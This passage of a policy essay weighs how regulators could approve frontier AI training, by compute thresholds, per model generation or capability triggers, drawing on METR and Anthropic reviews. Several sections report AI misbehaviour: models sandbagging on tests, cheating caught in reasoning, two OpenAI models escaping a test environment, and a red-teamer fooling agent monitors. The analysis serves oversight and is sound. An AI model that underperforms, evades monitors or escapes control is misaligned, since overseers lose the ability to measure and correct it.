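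That advice has become worse as developers have put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and the same again on reinforcement learning, it crosses a threshold of 10^25 only if the regulator counts both. The rule also has to specify what to count within reinforcement learning. The model uses much of the computing power to generate attempts at its tasks, and a developer could argue that this is inference and that only the later adjustment of the weights is training.

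Distillation is harder to detect from the filing. A developer trains a new model on a strong model's outputs, which takes less computing power than training it from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for savings of up to about tenfold from this and related ways of reusing a model. A 2 × 10^24 run that uses distillation might therefore deserve the same attention as a 2 × 10^25 run that doesn't. This is the most worrying loophole for self-improvement, because a lab with a strong unreleased model can use that model to write the next one's training material.

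A developer can also enlarge a model it has already trained instead of starting again, which the same paper estimates saves 20% to 76% of the computing power. Or it can use more inference by letting a model work longer on each problem. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference can typically make up for about 100 times less training. A training threshold doesn't count this extra inference, although it may be how the company's agents do their best research.

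### A fixed number in a moving field

A fixed threshold restricts developers less each year, even honest ones that never split a run, because reaching a given ability takes less computing power over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed falls by a factor of three a year. After three years, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^23, and a developer could train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

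Such improvements would come from the example company's 50,000 small experiments, and a per-run rule exempts nearly all of them. The reviewer might examine every large run carefully while agents discover, in small runs that nobody files, how to make the large ones unnecessary. This seems to me worse than deliberate splitting, because an enforcement agency can punish splitting but would have no obvious grounds for acting against a company that had learned to train efficiently.

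The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows as developers keep spending more. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence, that there will be 103 to 306 models above that threshold and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528, so governments should be cautious about basing staffing plans on the projection of 200.

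A reviewer would receive more filings than there are models in these counts. Epoch AI leaves out models that companies never reveal, and counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, as one model, but they could easily need two approvals under a per-run rule. Failed runs would need approval too.

A regulator could keep its workload steady by tying the threshold to the largest current model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that about 15 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest. But the threshold would rise with the frontier, so a level of training that was dangerous last year would become exempt even as it became cheaper to reach. The threshold has to fall to protect against algorithmic gains. The MIRI draft allows for this, since in an emergency the head of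 its technical body can change a threshold immediately for 30 days before the two governments have to agree.

### Adding the runs together

The natural response to run-splitting is an aggregation rule, under which the regulator adds up the computing power used across all of a model's training runs. The EU's test already refers to the "cumulative" amount used for training, and California's test includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Under such a rule, the company that stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would need approval soon after it restarted.

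American environmental law has long dealt with this tactic. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects, and courts have stopped agencies from dividing one project into pieces that look too small to matter. Courts commonly ask whether a piece has "independent utility", meaning it would make sense to build it without the others. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against an energy regulator that had separately reviewed connected upgrades to one gas pipeline. Where a project ends is still a matter of judgment, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told courts to defer more to agencies on that question.

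The test works well for the simplest case, a training run divided into four parts. The second part has no purpose without the first, so a regulator could treat all four as one run. The test works less well for a research program. A small experiment on training data has some use by itself, but the company may be doing it only to prepare for a big run in June. If the regulator groups together everything that contributes to the June model, including the experiments, the teacher model and the agents that wrote the code, it is approving the whole program rather than a single run.

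Aggregation can also produce too many filings. Once a model's total exceeds the threshold, every descendant exceeds it too, so even a short fine-tuning run would need approval unless the rule sets a minimum. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that American regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because performance gains became statistically significant at about 14.4%. A developer could still add 14% five times, for a total of 70%, without approval unless the rule counts all the compute added since the last approval.

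A workable version would keep a running total of each model's training compute, carry it over with the weights, and require a new filing whenever the total had grown by 15% since the last approval. For distillation, the developer would have to name the teacher model, and the reviewer would apply a multiplier. The multiplier would be a rough guess because, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, existing estimates of the compute savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them. A company with a new method would also know the true figure long before the regulator did.

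### When approval becomes a habit

A reviewer who receives 200 filings a year from one company may start approving them without much thought. The best figures on this come from a more routine kind of approval, the permission that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally requested from its user before running commands or changing files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

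Users accept 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so users could accept this many without being careless. But in an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

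Many users had also turned step-by-step approval into blanket approval themselves. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An overworked government agency might do something similar by creating a fast track for "routine" runs and then widening it, though it could not switch off a statute.

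Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces the human with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company therefore had an incentive to show humans performing poorly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had no code of their own to lose and approving the command had no real consequences. I would not use the 13.6% figure as an estimate outside that experiment.

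An expert regulator should have some advantages over these testers. The example company's filings would arrive every couple of days, not every minute, so reviewers would have time to read them. Reviewers would also have training and colleagues, and their names would be on their decisions. A filing for a run is also more like a plan than a command, and Claude Code's users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. People evidently push back when they have something substantial to read, although users may reject a plan because it misses the point of the task rather than because it is dangerous.

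Other features of the job would make it harder. Dangerous runs would probably be rare, and experiments on visual search, the task of an airport baggage screener, have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The testers faced a command that was clearly dangerous if they read it, whereas a bad training run may look like the previous 60 good ones. The company's agents may also write the filings, and they would easily produce 200 fluent and complete documents. Fatigue would be less of a problem for the expert than a growing belief that this company's files are always fine.

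The evidence therefore gives reason to worry about the direction of the effect but little indication of its size. A high approval rate would not settle the question either, because companies learn what a reviewer will accept and drop or fix other proposals before filing. A regulator could get better evidence by copying the experiment's design. Every few months, it could put a deliberately flawed filing among the real ones, with the flaw in the code or data rather than the summary, and check whether the reviewer stops the run.

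## Approval of each new model generation

Under a per-generation rule, the example company would file six times a year, and its 200 large training runs would need no separate approval. A full-time official could spend about 333 hours on each model, compared with 10 hours on each run if every run needed approval. A national reviewer could probably keep up too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If each matched the example company's pace, the reviewer would receive about 30 filings a year.

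A finished model is also easier to judge than a plan, because testers can give it tasks, try to trick it and watch how it behaves. Since each model is used to build the next, approval by generation means the reviewer would have tested every model that does the research, not only Model 0. The reviewer could also check each time whether the old monitoring still worked.

If the reviewer refuses a model, the company can keep using the previous one. Refusal is therefore less disruptive than shutting down a whole program, and the reviewer would be under less pressure to let a faulty model through. But research would continue in the meantime, so a refusal might not gain much time. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI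 guardrails in new essay*). The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that a delay like this, with research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Keeping a finished model out of the research should gain more time, because the company would have to work without its most capable model.

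### When a model counts as new

The simplest rule would require approval whenever a developer gives a model a new name or version number. Anyone could apply it, but the developer chooses the names and could deploy a much stronger model under an old name. Unreleased models may have no public name at all. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal system that appears in the company's *Risk Report* (2026) only as "Model 2". The rule would also require approval for harmless models, such as a smaller and cheaper version sold under a new name.

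Drafters could instead use computing power, counting a model as new when its total training compute is, say, double that of the last approved model. The developer would know before training began whether a model would count as new, and inspectors could check the compute figure against the chips used. But as methods improve, a company could train a much stronger model with the same compute, and it would not count as a new generation.

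A capability index, which combines results from many tests into one score, comes closer to measuring what the reviewer cares about. A model would count as new when its score rose by a set amount. But a single score can hide a large change in one ability. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, Anthropic's other leading model at the time, but it was better in some areas and worse in others. On an index it might look like a minor upgrade. If a model like this had gained a lot in designing AI experiments and lost a little everywhere else, a reviewer concerned with self-improvement would still consider it a major change.

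The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June avoids this averaging. It would require a company to publish a new system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, when it generally releases a model that is "materially more capable" in any one of four risk categories. The categories are biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research and development. An approval rule could apply the same test to internal models, although reviewers would still need good measurements of each ability.

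The remaining option is general wording. Amodei has proposed a waiting period for models with "significantly greater capabilities". According to Lotz, the company's trial of a shorter wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". If "the frontier" means the best model anywhere, a company in second place could upgrade several times without advancing it.

Vague wording has some advantages. A developer can't design a model to fall just below a threshold if the rule doesn't set one, and the reviewer can consider abilities that no test covers. But the developer interprets the wording first, when it decides whether to seek approval. To address this, the developer could be required to send the reviewer a short notice and test results for every model it starts using, and the reviewer could decide which ones need full approval. This would add some paperwork, but the decision would no longer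 rest with the developer, which gains from avoiding review.

The definition strongly affects how much a rule can slow development. When the AI Futures Project modeled Amodei's waiting period, it assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

### How small upgrades avoid review

Suppose the rule requires approval for any model that scores at least 5 points higher than the one before it on a capability index. The example company's six models each gain 8 points, for a total of 48 over the year, and all six need approval. The company could instead gain the same 48 points by deploying 24 upgrades of 2 points each, none of which would need approval.

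The company might do this without meaning to evade the rule. Engineers often prefer frequent small updates because they make the cause of a fault easier to find. The test in Anthropic's June framework has this weakness because it compares each model with those the developer has "previously deployed", so every small upgrade raises the baseline for the next. The framework partly compensates by requiring a risk report at least every six months that discusses material changes since the previous one.

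As with training compute, measuring from the last *approved* model solves most of the problem:

| Upgrade | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the last approved model | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 2 points | No |
| 2 | 2 points | 4 points | No |
| 3 | 2 points | 6 points | Yes |
| 4 | 2 points | 2 points | No |
| 5 | 2 points | 4 points | No |
| 6 | 2 points | 6 points | Yes |

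The company would now file for every third upgrade, or eight times a year. If the threshold is *T* points, any model in use without its own approval must be less than *T* points above one the reviewer has approved, regardless of the number of upgrades. Under the original rule, *n* upgrades could together add almost *n* × *T* points.

Some of Anthropic's risk assessments already cover more than one model. Its February 2026 report on automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", according to METR (2026). In a 2025 assessment, Anthropic went further and argued that its findings on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer could likewise write an approval that covers minor successors until one of its stated conditions changes.

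To compare a new model with the last approved one, the company has to keep a copy of the approved model. Test makers revise their tests and add harder questions, so a new model's score means little unless the old model is tested on the same version. A refused model should not become the new baseline, because a company could then benefit from submitting a model it expected the reviewer to refuse.

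Even a perfect index would miss some important changes, because two models with the same score may behave very differently if developers trained them differently. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* argues in part that the specific training processes behind the company's models were somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with the developer's intentions across many situations. A new training process would undermine that argument even if the score stayed the same. The rule should therefore also require a filing when the training method changes substantially. It should also require one when safeguards become weaker, which the June framework already treats as a reason for a new system card.

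### Amodei's principles for legislation

On November 30, 2026, Amodei set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has long favored mandatory risk assessments for models on sale. His new proposal would require them much earlier, each time a company began training a new frontier model and again when it began using one internally. Each assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. The example company would do 12 a year, two for each generation, and would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

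Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would also test the models. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company and check whether its safety measures worked as described. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei would add the waiting period before a new model could help improve later ones, and other measures to control the pace of frontier AI development.

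These principles would cover the steps that matter for self-improvement, but they would not require approval. A company could start training once it had finished its own assessment and continue unless the government intervened. Training would go ahead even if officials were too busy to read the assessment. A legislature could turn the proposal into an approval rule by adding one sentence requiring companies to wait for an answer.

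Embedded evaluators would make officials more likely to hear about a problem in time. Anthropic has begun to try this. From October 15, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

In an earlier exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents by playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Testing a model on its own would not have exposed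 these faults, which were in the company's monitoring software.

Lifland supports the assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He expects unavoidable arguments over blocking, because risk assessment is not yet advanced enough to settle them. He would still give the government the power to block, because he trusts companies less than the government to weigh the public's risks against their own gains. Amodei does not define "unacceptable", so a lot would depend on how a statute defined it.

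### The narrower standard in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had already circulated a draft bill in Congress with a much stricter standard for blocking a model. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Under it, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

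The numbers mirror California's AI laws, but the draft would make them a condition for stopping a model. The word "imminent" is also stricter than "foreseeable and material", which Anthropic's framework used in June to define catastrophic risk.

The draft's list of dangers leaves out automated research, which the June framework included. This is a serious gap for self-improvement. Suppose a new model is harmless in itself but could build a far more capable successor within three months. The harm would come from a model that did not yet exist, so the Commerce Department would have trouble proving that the harm was imminent. Officials could argue that the successor was likely to escape control, but by the time they had strong evidence, the company might already have trained it.

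Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could block a model. No other department or agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A court would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, which is a reasonable aim. The June framework included court enforcement as one option, though it suggested temporary orders or fast-tracked lawsuits for imminent catastrophic risks.

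Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a license. They would report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had worried about "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random.

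Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft would create "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's wider record but accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If Congress followed that advice, a state could probably add its own approval requirement.

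### How the United States reviewed models in 2026

While these proposals were taking shape, the US government was already deciding on individual models, with much less procedure than any of the proposals envisaged. President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2, according to Coin Insider. Review before release was voluntary under the order. Amodei called the order incremental progress and asked for mandatory tests covering hacking, biology, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

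Anthropic soon had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks, around June and July, to comply with export controls before restoring access. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and divide the model into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By July 29 OpenAI had released one version, GPT-5.6 Sol.

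These cases show that a government can hold up a leading model for weeks and then let it return. They also show officials comparing a new model with one they had already dealt with, roughly as a rule based on the last approved model would require. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and they give a reviewer no obvious standard for deciding whether a developer may use a model to build the next one. Nolan says the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so OpenAI would have struggled to predict what would satisfy officials.

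Review at release also missed models that companies used only internally. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated before its release, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A rule covering internal use would have required a review of both models before OpenAI used them internally, though the reviewer might not have predicted the break-in.

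A mandatory review would need enough staff to be effective. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, before a model's release. CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the review's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time. The institute suggests that, with so few frontier labs, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

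### What METR's review could establish

METR's review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* shows how much a careful assessment can establish with today's methods. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July 15, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The report mainly covered Mythos 5 and Model 2 but also considered the company's other models. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low.

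Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

An assessment of this kind can support approval of a particular model, but the approval should expire as soon as a significantly more capable model arrives. This is a good argument for approving each generation separately. Each review will probably be harder than the last, because once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reviewer can no longer treat its limited abilities as evidence of safety. The reviewer then has to judge the model's goals and the safeguards around it, where METR found the evidence least convincing.

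METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

With wider access, METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and an expert reviewer can study the same models and disagree about this, the company should not be the only judge of whether a new model needs approval.

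METR published the October review 97 days after the report's coverage ended. At the example company's pace, at least one more generation would have appeared by then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the cutoff. A late review can still have value, but a reviewer who had to decide before a model entered use would have to work much faster or make the company wait.

METR has also tried assessing companies as a whole. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week period. METR considers regular company-wide assessments much more promising for misalignment than examining a single model when it goes on sale. Regular assessments can catch changes a company makes between model generations, such as altering its monitors or giving agents new permissions. A reviewer could combine the two by approving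 each new model before use and inspecting the whole company every few months.

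## Review only past a capability threshold

Requiring approval for every generation means also reviewing models that nobody has much reason to fear. A threshold rule avoids this by starting review only when a company's models reach a measured level of ability.

Legislators would choose an ability, such as doing AI research without help, and a way to measure it. They would decide what level is dangerous and set the trigger below it to leave a safety margin. The company or an outside evaluator would then test the company's best model at regular intervals, and review would begin once a model reached the trigger.

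If Model 4 is the example company's first model to reach the capability threshold, and the rule then requires approval of each generation, the company files three times that year instead of six. A company that builds models for customer service might never file, even if it trains a model large enough to exceed a compute threshold. The exemption is temporary for a leading developer, since its next model will rarely be less capable than its last.

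### How companies word their thresholds

Frontier companies already have thresholds for automated AI research in their voluntary safety policies. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

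For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI abilities improving at double the normal rate, which means two years of progress in one. The normal rate is either the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is faster. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, "effective" compute grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

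OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

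Under these definitions, a company whose progress had doubled might have reached Anthropic's threshold but still be far from OpenAI's Critical level. A law would need one definition that applies to every company.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security at High, and a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework calls for tighter security, and for a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before large-scale internal use.

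Crossing Anthropic's threshold mostly triggers work by the company itself. It plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and logs of all critical development activity, which AI will search for threats. It also promises outside review of its risk reports. The reviewer has 30 days to comment publicly but cannot block anything, and Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in situations that depend on its competitors, for example if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model past the threshold.

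This retreats from the company's first policy, which, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a reasonable objection to a voluntary pause, but a much weaker one to a law that binds every developer.

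### Two thresholds that are not triggers

Clymer and colleagues ask separately how much of the research AI does and how quickly it could produce dangerous abilities, two questions that Anthropic's threshold combines. A lab passes their first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its output more than laying off half its research staff. For example, a lab that would lose 20% of its output without the agents and 45% without half the staff is below the threshold. If the figures are 40% and 35% a year later, the lab has passed it, partly because the agents do more and partly because the staff matter less.

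The comparison is easy to understand, but it couldn't settle an argument with a regulator. A lab could estimate the first figure by taking agents away from a few teams for two weeks, but finding the second would require laying off half its researchers, which it will not do.

A lab reaches the second threshold when AI agents could improve to catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help. Abilities are catastrophic if they could be used to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The limit on computing power is generous, at less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, and the human help is limited to a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never reach this threshold, because it may be impossible to improve that quickly with so little computing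 power through software alone. A lab can only forecast whether it has reached the threshold, since the only direct test would be to let the agents try.

By the first threshold, developers should understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. By the second, they should be telling their governments promptly about catastrophic risks and have security good enough to stop well-resourced thieves. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so developers need to start well before they reach either threshold.

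### How Anthropic's threshold was reached

When a capability threshold triggers review, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic found in 2026. In February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models already scored so high that the tests could hardly detect further improvement. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

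Anthropic rewrote the threshold in its February policy and revised it again in April and July. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold is not met when AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays level because something else has slowed down. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The decision is defensible, but it also means that a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and remain below the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

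In August the company reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, still described the new model's effect on Anthropic's research as in line with current trends, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November METR's central estimate was a doubling, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, so the factor could have been below or above two.

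Well-informed people disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not done so by July 15. On November 6, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had by then. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence.

Four days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, did not count that model as having met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research.

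A regulator would still need a date for when the company crossed the threshold. METR thinks the company may already have crossed it by July 15, 118 days before November 10, when the company said it had. In that time, the example company would finish about two model generations without review.

Anthropic also acknowledged in a filing to investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Much of the evidence arrives late, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after somebody has done the research and trained the model. Counting expected acceleration would allow an earlier trigger, but outsiders would then have to check a forecast. Zinner notes that the material Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included forecasts for future models. A regulator would need access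 to such forecasts to check them.

### How large a margin has to be

METR usually measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

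At that pace, the horizon of a company's models grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. That factor is about 3.2 over six months, so if a company tests twice a year, the horizon could more than triple between tests.

Suppose legislators consider a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of work, dangerous, and want a reviewer's decision before any model reaches it. The company tests every six months, and the review takes 30 days while development continues. A model could score just under the trigger in January, and nobody would test its successors until July. By the time the reviewer decided in August, the horizon would have grown 3.8-fold. So the trigger can be no higher than 160 ÷ 3.8, or about 42 hours.

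| Time between tests | Growth by the end of a 30-day review | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.2 times | 13 hours |
| 6 months | 3.8 times | 42 hours |
| 3 months | 2.2 times | 74 hours |
| 2 months (each generation of the example company) | 1.8 times | 90 hours |

If METR's trend continues, the best public models would pass 42 hours around the end of January 2027 and 160 hours in late August. With tests every six months, the margin would start review seven months earlier, and most models reviewed in that time would be harmless by the legislators' standard.

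Even this margin depends on perfect measurement and a steady trend. If a model's true horizon could be twice the measured one, the trigger has to fall to 21 hours, which the best public models had already passed by November. If the doubling time shortened to 2.5 months, horizons would grow sevenfold in seven months, and a model just under the 42-hour trigger could have successors at about 290 hours before the reviewer decided. AI speeding up AI research would probably shorten the doubling time, so a margin based on past growth is most likely to fail in the situation the rule exists for.

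More frequent testing allows a smaller margin, but it makes the tests worse. Anthropic's original policy called for tests every three months, with a buffer so that they would give warning before a model with six times the effective compute could become dangerous. In October 2024 the company changed the interval to six months, or sooner if effective compute grew fourfold, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test less thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold figure, since nobody could confidently predict how large the buffer should be. Horizons have grown so much since then that a six-month gap is now riskier.

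### Why these abilities are getting harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues also find that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, partly because of cost. To establish that a task takes a person 32 hours, testers have to pay skilled people to do it. Having two people do each of 50 such tasks would take 3,200 person-hours, plus the time needed to invent the tasks. Human performance also stops being a useful comparison once models match or beat the people, as they now usually do on METR's coding and optimization tasks.

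Testers can most easily score work with checkable answers, but much of research is choosing questions or interpreting strange results. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, where experts may disagree about how well a model did. Epoch AI found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. A model's horizon on software tasks might overstate its ability to run a research program, but it might also be the right measure to watch, because so much of AI research is software.

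Companies have the same trouble with their own tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This problem is especially serious for a threshold rule, because the tests stop measuring gains just as models approach the threshold.

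### Scores that come out too low

A company that wants to stay below a threshold can start with its choice of tests. One test in Epoch AI's analysis gives models no external tools, and progress on it has not accelerated as it has elsewhere. A company could defend that test as a fair measure of reasoning, and using it would also delay review.

The company can also make too little effort to bring out what a model can do, which researchers call weak elicitation. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each try. With five independent tries, and some way to recognize a correct answer, its chance is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A company using the model for research would run it five times, so a test that allows one try underestimates what the model can do in practice. This can happen without bad intent. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques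 such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is more troubling. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies might train their models to do badly on tests of AI research. A model with goals of its own might also underperform without such training, if it could tell it was being tested and that a high score would bring restrictions.

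AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect sandbagging. One method is to train the model briefly on AI research tasks. If its score jumps, it probably had the ability already. Another is to have automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained a model to underperform. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar effort on a smaller scale. Before the release of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the measurements could be misleading. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The approach also depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing.

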